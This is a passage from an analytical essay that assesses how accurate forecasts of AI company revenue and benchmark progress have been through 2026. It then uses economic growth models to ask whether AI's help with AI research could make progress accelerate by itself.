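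The companies' accounts also suggest that sales paid for only a small part of AI development until recently. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 at more than $8 billion. Its revenue was $4.6 billion, so its costs must have been at least $12.6 billion, and sales covered little more than a third of them. Investors paid for most of the work of developing the models that sold well in early 2026, though adoption may have helped attract those investors. By the third quarter of 2026, sales covered about 97 per cent of Anthropic's operating costs and, on an adjusted basis, just under half of OpenAI's. Feedback through sales may therefore matter more to forecasts made now than it did to those in the tables.

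Anthropic's catch-up growth, meaning customers it won from OpenAI, explains part of the error in forecasts of the largest company's revenue. *AI 2027*'s figure for September 2026 was too low by a factor of 1.9 compared with Anthropic's $71 billion, but would have been too low by a factor of only 1.3 compared with OpenAI's $50 billion. Catch-up growth can't explain why forecasts of the two companies' combined revenue were too low, because a customer who switches from one to the other adds nothing to the total.

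Another explanation is that coding agents crossed a threshold, which You and Bye date to around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. This fits well with the timing of Anthropic's growth, which sped up from about 15 per cent a month in the second half of 2025 to about 40 per cent in early 2026. Ehsan reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to the third quarter. That number grew about 12.5×, and quarterly revenue grew 12.3×. Revenue therefore seems to have grown mainly because many more customers became large ones, as one would expect if the product had become good enough for a new group of buyers, though some of the new large customers were probably small customers already.

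However, a threshold crossed in late 2025 can't explain errors in forecasts for that year. The AI 2025 survey's forecasts were too low even before coding agents took off, and much of that error came from a wrong starting figure. The threshold also makes the record harder to learn from, because forecasters could perhaps have assigned a probability to a breakthrough in coding, but few could have known when it would come.

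The least accurate forecasters for 2026 had assumed that growth would slow down soon. They would have done better by simply assuming that each company's revenue would keep growing by the same multiple. Anthropic's revenue grew by an average of 10.6× a year from 2023 to 2025, and OpenAI's grew about 3.5× in 2025, from $3.7 billion to $13 billion. Repeating those multiples gives the forecasts below. The expected outcomes are based on each company's fourth-quarter revenue matching its latest run rate.

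| Revenue in 2026 | Company's target | Past growth repeated | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $15 billion | $48 billion | $53 billion |
| OpenAI | $30 billion | $46 billion | $35 billion |
| Combined | $45 billion | $94 billion | $88 billion |

Simple extrapolation was too high for OpenAI and too low for Anthropic, but it came within about 7 per cent of their combined revenue. The companies' targets added up to only half of that revenue. Extrapolating required no theory of feedback, catch-up or thresholds, so the best single explanation for the low forecasts of 2026 is that forecasters did not extrapolate. However, it is easy to pick the right rule in hindsight, and base rates gave forecasters a sensible reason to expect slower growth.

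By the same rule, Anthropic's revenue in 2027 would be more than $560 billion and OpenAI's more than $120 billion. For that to happen, their combined run rate would have to average five times its October level in 2027. If it kept growing as fast as it did in the three months to October, it would reach about that level only in the summer of 2028.

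## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey predicted only half the revenue that AI companies earned, but they were much better at predicting what AI systems would be able to do a year later. Forecasts for several years ahead have been much less accurate. Most of the large errors came from expecting AI to take years to reach capabilities that it reached within months.

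### One year ahead

Five of the survey's questions each asked for the best score any AI system would reach on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing systems) by the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the median forecasts of the 421 respondents. The scores in brackets include results from o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
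|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Human experts score 1 on RE-Bench, so the respondents correctly expected AI to overtake them. The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast made before o3 appeared was about 30 per cent below the eventual score, and the median made afterwards was about 10 per cent above it.

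The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Few respondents explained their forecasts, but some of those who did had not extrapolated from past scores. Many also thought that companies would avoid reporting results that made their models look dangerous. The error on OSWorld is harder to interpret, because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

The respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. Some gave a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome. On the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 per cent of these ranges contained it, compared with 58 per cent on revenue. Other groups have been more overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked his readers for 90 per cent ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about programming contests, the answers overlapped so little that at most half could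 be right.

The survey's respondents weren't typical experts. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That outlook may have made the group's forecasts more accurate overall, but respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark results no better than those who expected them later.

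### Several years ahead

The LEAP panel asked a broader range of experts about longer periods. The table compares the panel's median forecasts, and Todd's own, with the outcomes so far.

| Question | Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts | 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| | Public | 2030 | 50% | |
| | Todd | End of 2026 | 32% | |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark | Experts | 2026 | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
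| | Experts | End of 2030 | 33% | |
| | Todd | End of 2026 | 23% | |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts | End of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| | Todd | End of 2026 | 6 hours | |

The expert and public forecasts for FrontierMath come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Only 23 per cent of the experts expected a score of 90 per cent or more by 2030, and AI reached that score more than four years early. Traders on a small play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, did better. In July 2025, they put the chance of reaching 80 per cent by the end of 2026 at about 57 per cent.

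The programming forecasts became outdated even faster. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. However, a reader commented on the institute's post that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points.

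The panel forecast time horizons in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest time horizon at that point was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This figure was already close to the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

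The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important in the field. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

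Experts on the LEAP panel were closer, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to Aigazine, they gave a 20 per cent chance by 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 4 per cent a year, and AI seems to have succeeded after roughly one year. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, because he expected coming up with new ideas to be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the result. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, called the prediction "pure fantasy".

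### Earlier forecasts

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In mid-2021, superforecasters predicted scores for June 2022 on two benchmarks, in a contest that Planned Obsolescence describes. They expected 57 per cent on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, but the best model reached 68. They expected about 13 per cent on MATH, a set of school competition problems, but the best model reached 50. The contest's organiser, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, had expected even slower progress on MATH. A year later he forecast both benchmarks again, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges.

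The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought experts and superforecasters together in 2022, also produced low forecasts. Superforecasters again expected too little progress on the benchmarks, while AI researchers did reasonably well. Both groups thought that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only $100–180 million. State of AI Report (2026), which has published yearly predictions since 2018, predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training one model. The report marked this as a miss a year later but says that spending has since passed that level.

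In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges their forecasts "just right" overall, whereas some other groups underestimated progress. The researchers overestimated progress in robotics and game-playing and underestimated it in language. These errors partly cancelled out, so a different mix of questions would have made the same people look too optimistic or too pessimistic.

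### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that some things would happen sooner than they did. In its scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI reached that value in October, according to AI Futures Project. The scenario also had AI scoring 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5 per cent.

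The scenario's most important forecast was that AI would make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In early 2026, AI Futures Project judged this speedup to be behind schedule, mainly because its researchers had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. One reason for caution was a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools.

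By November, the forecast that had looked too high to the same researchers in early 2026 looked too low. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. In their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, they had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. This assessment could change again because it depends on one uncertain estimate.

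Company leaders have often named dates that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks these three forecasts as wrong: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But it follows only 11 predictions, chosen for their prominence, and only five have come due. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

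Todd notes that he and most other forecasters predicted no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. This prediction was easier to get right, since large changes in either are rare. AI assisted 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, somewhat more than the typical forecast of 4 per cent. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey overestimated public concern. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

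### Which forecasters did best?

In Todd's comparison of 18 months of forecasts, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders came closest, overestimating it slightly.

The LEAP results only partly support this ranking. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on at least one question. Their median date for the first AI system to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The gap between superforecasters and experts is small compared with the errors they shared, so a forecaster would gain little by choosing one group over the other.

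Company leaders may also have made accurate forecasts for reasons that won't last. They can see unreleased models, which helps them forecast a few months ahead. They have a commercial interest in predicting fast progress, and people who habitually predict fast progress would have looked accurate over the past two years even without special knowledge.

### Why did forecasters expect too little?

Todd traces his own errors to two mistakes. The first was misjudging the trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then continued at the faster pace.

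The LEAP forecasts of time horizons show how much the choice of trend matters. The median expert expected the time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of December, which implies doubling about every seven months, the long-run rate METR had reported. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had already revised their estimates of the current doubling time to 4 and 4.5 months. Starting from the same 1.5 hours, a four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of six.

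Todd's second mistake was to misread percentage scores. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, and not merely from 10 to 12. One way to see this is to convert each score into odds, the ratio of tasks solved to tasks not solved:

odds = score / (100 − score)

A rise in score from 2 to 4 per cent roughly doubles the odds, from 0.020 to 0.042. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent multiplies them by 2.25, and so does a rise from 80 to 90. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, goes up by about the same amount in all three cases. If the odds grow exponentially, as the ratio of new to old technology does in the Fisher–Pry model, the log-odds follow a straight line and the percentage score follows an S-curve.

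Measuring in log-odds also changes the relative sizes of the errors in the AI 2025 survey. Respondents' forecasts were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 13 points too low on OSWorld, but both errors are a factor of about 1.75 in the odds. The Cybench error is still the largest, at a factor of 2.8.

FrontierMath can show how much this mistake matters. Suppose that at the end of 2025, when the best score was 40.7 per cent, a forecaster had assumed that the year's progress would continue at the same pace until September 2026. The forecast would depend on the scale used to measure progress and on the starting score. The best score in late 2024 was 2 per cent before o3, and 18.7 per cent with o3 on Epoch AI's own test.

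| Score taken as the start of 2025's progress | September 2026 if percentage points keep rising at the same pace | September 2026 if log-odds keep rising at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% |
| 18.7% (with o3) | 57% | 61% |

The forecast was 91 per cent, and the actual score was 94 per cent. The odds had risen from 0.0204 to 0.686 in about a year, a factor of 33.6. At the same pace, they would rise by a factor of 33.6^0.75, or about 14, in another nine months. That gives odds of 9.6, which is a score of 91 per cent.

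Using log-odds adds 21 points to the forecast in the first row but only 4 in the second. A forecaster who used log-odds but treated o3 as a jump unlikely to happen again would still have been more than 30 points too low. Misjudging the trend was therefore a more serious mistake in this case than using the wrong scale. Log-odds may not follow a straight line either, because a benchmark can contain a group of much harder problems, or faulty ones that no system can solve.

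### How much can the record show?

The record contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. Todd scored only five of his own formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within his ranges, but his forecasts for the other two, scores on the benchmarks FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low. Epoch AI notes that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general capability. The two misses may therefore be little more than one piece of evidence that AI models improved faster than expected.

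The accuracy record also depends on which questions forecasters were asked. Most benchmarks cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. AI companies can easily train models on such tasks, and some employ people to raise their scores on particular benchmarks. A record based on robotics or household chores might be very different.

The form of a question can determine the direction of the errors. Forecasts of a number for a fixed date, like those in the LEAP survey, can be too high or too low. But a prediction that an event will happen by a certain date counts as correct even if the event happens much earlier, so it can fail only by setting the date too early. This helps explain why the State of AI Report, which makes most of its predictions in this form, says that its misses were mostly of timing. Of its 69 graded predictions, 33 were right, 13 partly right and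 23 wrong. The report's writers grade their own predictions and deliberately choose unusual events, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but tell readers little.

Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once AI systems solve nearly all the tasks. The experts forecast a score of 75 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, which can be at most 25 points too low because scores can't exceed 100 per cent. The error is clearer in years than in points, because AI passed the forecast level more than four years early.

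Nearly all of these outcomes come from 2025 and 2026. If progress had returned to its pre-2024 pace, forecasters who predicted a pace between the two trends would have been slightly too optimistic, and Todd might have concluded that they should have trusted the longer trend. The repeated underestimates since 2021 are a reason to expect more underestimates, but they don't show how large the next error will be.

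### Feedback or a misjudged trend?

The timing suggests that AI's help with AI research explains only a small part of why forecasters expected too little. This help could have contributed to the errors by speeding up progress in a way that past trends don't show, but the faster trend began in 2024, when AI tools were much weaker. By the end of 2025, AI had passed Todd's forecasts for the end of 2026 on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

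The most direct evidence on this channel comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the result as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

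Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. METR's staff guess that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but think that other factors played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence could be read in more than one way.

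Even if METR's central estimate is right, the acceleration is too recent to explain the largest errors. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, the 11 months from October 2025 to September 2026 would bring about 21 months of progress. A forecaster who had judged the 2024–25 trend correctly but expected no acceleration would have been about 10 months behind. At 2.8 times the earlier pace, the gap would be about 20 months. The median expert's forecast for FrontierMath was wrong by more than four years, so most of that error must have another cause. The most likely one is that experts misjudged the earlier trend.

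Feedback may have helped create the faster trend, if ChatGPT's success persuaded investors to pay for more computing capacity and research. The forecasting record can't confirm this, because a forecaster could have avoided most of the error by extending the recent trend without knowing what caused it.

Forecasts of acceleration are a better test of whether people underestimate feedback, but few exist. METR (2025) reports that experts gave a median 20.5 per cent chance, and superforecasters 18 per cent, that AI progress would accelerate threefold if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. METR's estimate for Anthropic is nearer twofold, though its staff would not be surprised by a figure close to three. If other companies show a similar acceleration and AI's share of it holds up, forecasters will have underestimated the feedback as well as the trend.

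## When is a feedback loop strong enough to make growth accelerate?

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly with AI's help. This may be a single boost, after which progress settles at the new pace or slows again. Growth keeps accelerating by itself only if each improvement speeds up later research more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Economists have expressed this comparison as a number that researchers can, in principle, measure.

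### Improvement that builds on earlier improvement

The theory starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as developers need less training computation to reach a given level of capability. For example, the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. In Jones's model, the improvement that researchers make in a year is

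A′ = L^λ A^s

where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is the elasticity of improvement with respect to labour, and s is its elasticity with respect to the level already reached. Past progress can help researchers by giving them better tools and ideas to build on, or hold them back because they have already found the easiest improvements. If the help is greater, s is positive.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

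A′/A = L^λ A^(s − 1)

If the amount of labour stays fixed, growth accelerates only when s is above 1.

When s is below 1, a growing number of researchers can keep A growing at a steady rate. If s is 0.4 and λ is 1, research labour has to grow 0.6 times as fast as A. The inverse of that ratio, λ/(1 − s), is the return to research. It is about 1.7 in this case, so each doubling of research labour supports about 1.7 doublings of A.

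*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that many industries need ever more research to keep growing at the same rate. Chipmakers, for example, needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density every two years. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that s is well below 1 in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors. But returns to research can be high even as they diminish. In the four decades from the early 1970s, the number of researchers doubled a little over four times and chip density doubled about 20 times, a return of nearly five doublings in density per doubling in researchers.

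### Adding AI's help with research

Unlike chips and crops, AI models can carry out research. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which then helps researchers find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Its strength is the product of two elasticities, that of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency (k) and that of further improvement with respect to capability (c). If k is 0.8 and c is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent, which raises the yearly improvement by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per cent.

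The direct effect, s, is a loop too. Since both loops start from A and end in further improvement of A, their strengths add up, and growth accelerates by itself if

s + ck > 1

With s at 0.4, the total is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.8 − 1) ≈ 0.87, a 13 per cent fall. If AI becomes more useful in research and c rises to 0.9, the total is 0.4 + 0.72 = 1.12, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 9 per cent.

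The table assumes that A initially grows at a pace that would double it in a year, and that outside inputs such as human labour stay fixed.

| Total strength | Growth rate after one doubling | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time to complete ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no help from AI) | 66% of the starting rate | 2% | 151 years |
| 0.8 | 87% | 25% | 22 years |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 10 years |
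| 1.12 | 109% | 230% | 7 years |

A feedback loop too weak to make growth accelerate can still make it much faster. Adding the weaker core loop cuts the time for ten doublings from 151 years to 22, even though growth slows throughout. It would be hard to tell from early data which side of the threshold a technology is on, because the first doubling takes about 13 months when the total is 0.8, below the threshold, and 11½ months when it is 1.12, above it.

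The condition also explains why automating all AI research might not be enough for runaway growth. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, each generation of machines will improve on the last by a smaller percentage. This could prevent the intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 would unquestionably follow from a machine able to design better machines. Conversely, growth could accelerate while people still do part of the research, as long as the total is above 1.

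The total can also change as technology improves. If it stayed at 1.12, A would become infinite after about 12 years, so no real technology could keep it there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training a model than with others, which would produce temporary growth spurts. Suppose training has two stages that each cost $1 million, and AI can improve only the second. The first time AI halves the cost of that stage, the total cost falls by 25 per cent, from $2 million to $1.5 million. The next two halvings cut the total cost by 17 per cent and 10 per cent, and it can never fall below $1 million.

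Even a lasting acceleration in AI progress may not benefit customers. The core loop requires only that models get better at AI research, where a computer can check the results of many tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broad abilities most businesses need. A forecaster who correctly predicts that algorithmic progress will accelerate could therefore still be wrong to expect the same of revenue.

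### When revenue buys computing power

If better models do bring in more revenue, the company can buy more computing power and data. Some of it goes into training, which raises capability directly, and some into research, where it pays for experiments and for running AI agents. These economic loops need three more elasticities:

- y, of revenue with respect to capability
- t, of capability with respect to training compute and data
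- x, of algorithmic improvement with respect to the compute used in research

Cunningham and colleagues give the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as

ck/(1 − s) + yt + kyx/(1 − s) > 1

The first term is the core loop. Without the economic loops, it has to exceed 1 by itself for growth to accelerate, which is the earlier condition rearranged. The second term represents revenue spent on training compute and data, and the third represents revenue spent on compute for research. The formula assumes a company whose revenue is 10 per cent higher adds 10 per cent more compute and data each year.

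Suppose s, c and k are still 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, t is 0.8, and x and y are both 0.3. The three terms are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.12, which add up to 1.03. The core loop is too weak by itself to make growth accelerate, but adding revenue makes it just strong enough.

Multiplying the elasticities along each loop through A and adding the products would give the wrong answer here, because it leaves out a loop that bypasses algorithms. The sum would be 0.97, with 0.8 from the two original loops and 0.096 and 0.072 from the two economic loops. In the omitted loop, training compute raises capability, capability raises revenue, and revenue buys more training compute. If yt were above 1, this loop could make growth accelerate even if AI didn't help with research.

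The correct formula comes from a more general result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In it, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy where research in each sector can make research in others more productive. To apply their method, a forecaster lists every stock that builds up over time, such as algorithms, training compute and data, and records in a matrix how strongly each one speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. Davidson and colleagues conclude that automated research can overcome diminishing returns when technological and economic loops combine, and their calibrated simulation produces explosive growth within six years.

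In this formula, revenue can mean the sales of one company or the output of a whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues think the company version is plainly operating already. It is also easier to satisfy, because one company can buy many more chips without raising their price much, while a whole industry may not be able to. They also suggest replacing revenue with a company's whole budget, since investors have paid for much of AI development. y then measures how much more money a better model attracts from customers and investors together.

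### How delay sets the speed of a loop

An improved model helps research only after developers have tested it, released it to researchers and started using it to develop a successor. The length of that cycle affects how fast a feedback loop works, but not whether the loop makes growth accelerate.

Burtsev (2026) derives this in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* from a ratio that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The ratio divides the extra research productivity from a gain in capability by the extra difficulty of further progress. With the elasticities used above, it is ck/(1 − s), which equals 0.67 when c is 0.5 and 1.2 when c is 0.9. The formula does not include the delay, so a shorter cycle cannot push a ratio of 0.67 above 1.

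When the ratio is above 1, each development cycle can multiply the effect of an improvement by at most that ratio. With a ratio of 1.2, the effect can grow by up to 44 per cent a year if a cycle takes six months, but by less than 10 per cent if it takes two years. More researchers or computers can bring a company closer to this limit but not past it. Forecasts of acceleration therefore need to account for how long improvements take to reach the next model, as well as how large they are.

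Burtsev also allows for improvements that never reach the next model, perhaps because they fail a review or because nobody has the computing power to test them. If only 80 per cent of the gain gets through, a ratio of 1.2 falls to 0.96 and the loop no longer sustains itself. The loop's strength therefore depends on reviewing and testing, even if AI produces all the ideas.

Ideas that spread between companies can strengthen the feedback. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, because their combined ratio is 1.1. Measurements at a single company can therefore miss part of the feedback.

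Burtsev warns that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A company can progress quickly just by spending more, and a loop that has only recently passed the threshold amplifies improvements too slowly to notice. METR's finding for Anthropic is consistent with a loop above or below the threshold, since Anthropic's research inputs were growing throughout.

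### How strong is the loop in AI software?

Cunningham and colleagues report that historical studies put s below 1 for software, including AI algorithms, as in other industries. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that feedback would probably be strong enough for acceleration once AI can do all the research. The two findings are compatible because of that condition.

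If AI systems do the research, better algorithms let a laboratory run more of them on the same computers. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then doubles research effort, and growth accelerates if the return to research is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional test. A forecaster needs only two historical growth rates to check whether algorithmic efficiency has grown faster than the research effort behind it. Forethought finds that it probably has.

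The test depends heavily on the assumption that AI researchers can completely replace human ones. It also assumes that doubling their number doubles the useful work they do, which the title of Epoch AI's article suggests may not be true. Semiconductors would have passed the test easily, with a return of nearly 5, but chips never replaced chip designers, so growth still depended on hiring.

### The threshold of 15 per cent

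AI does only part of AI research today, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much it would have to contribute for growth to accelerate. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale. They leave out the economic loops, which they expect to work more slowly. The condition then becomes

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

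For the return to research, they use estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research inputs have also roughly tripled, which gives a return of 1. For the last term, they compare models' ECI scores with their training compute. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). They assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way.

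The middle term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by at least about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

They then estimate how much productivity has actually risen per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). To average 15 per cent a point, the gain would have to be more than ninefold.

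Both numbers are uncertain. The threshold depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates differ widely. The table assumes throughout that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, 9 per cent would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But inputs may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs overall were growing fivefold a year while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold would be about 23 per cent. Some evidence also suggests that new algorithms mainly help very large training runs. If so, the threshold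 would be higher, because new algorithms would add less to capability unless training compute also grew.

The estimate of 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent a point. Staff time is also only one input to research. If salaries make up about a third of the cost, as one study of model development found, even a true fourfold gain in staff productivity multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3 per cent a point.

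However, an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. If productivity had grown by 20 per cent over the first eight points, it would have had to grow by about 16 per cent per point over the last eight to produce the fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Cunningham and colleagues also propose estimating the effect from laboratories' spending instead of surveys. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI models shows how much its research depends on them. Older estimates imply that one more ECI point has the same effect as increasing AI labour by 15 to 30 per cent. If AI labour took 10 per cent of the research budget, each point would raise research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent. Even at the upper estimate, the share would have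 to pass 50 per cent to reach the threshold. Laboratories publish almost nothing about this spending, but Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still small compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

Based on these calculations, the core loop is probably still below the threshold but getting stronger. The evidence that it is strengthening is much better than the evidence on how far it is from the threshold, because plausible inputs put the threshold anywhere from 7 to over 20 per cent and the current effect anywhere from 2 to 16 per cent.

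### What the laboratories report

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures that might seem to measure the loop more directly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) sets out how the success of OpenAI's agents changed during the year:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
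| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers changed what they asked agents to do over those months, which could explain part of the improvement. If agents always succeeded at 60 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 26 to 72 per cent would raise the overall success rate from 23 to 46 per cent without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large is unlikely, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers as giving agents longer and higher-level tasks over time. But we can't tell from the success rate alone how much the agents improved, because the tasks changed too.

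Usage has risen even faster. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. These figures also measure effort rather than progress.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each of its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, including code written with AI. The Rundown AI describes another Anthropic measure, by which Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

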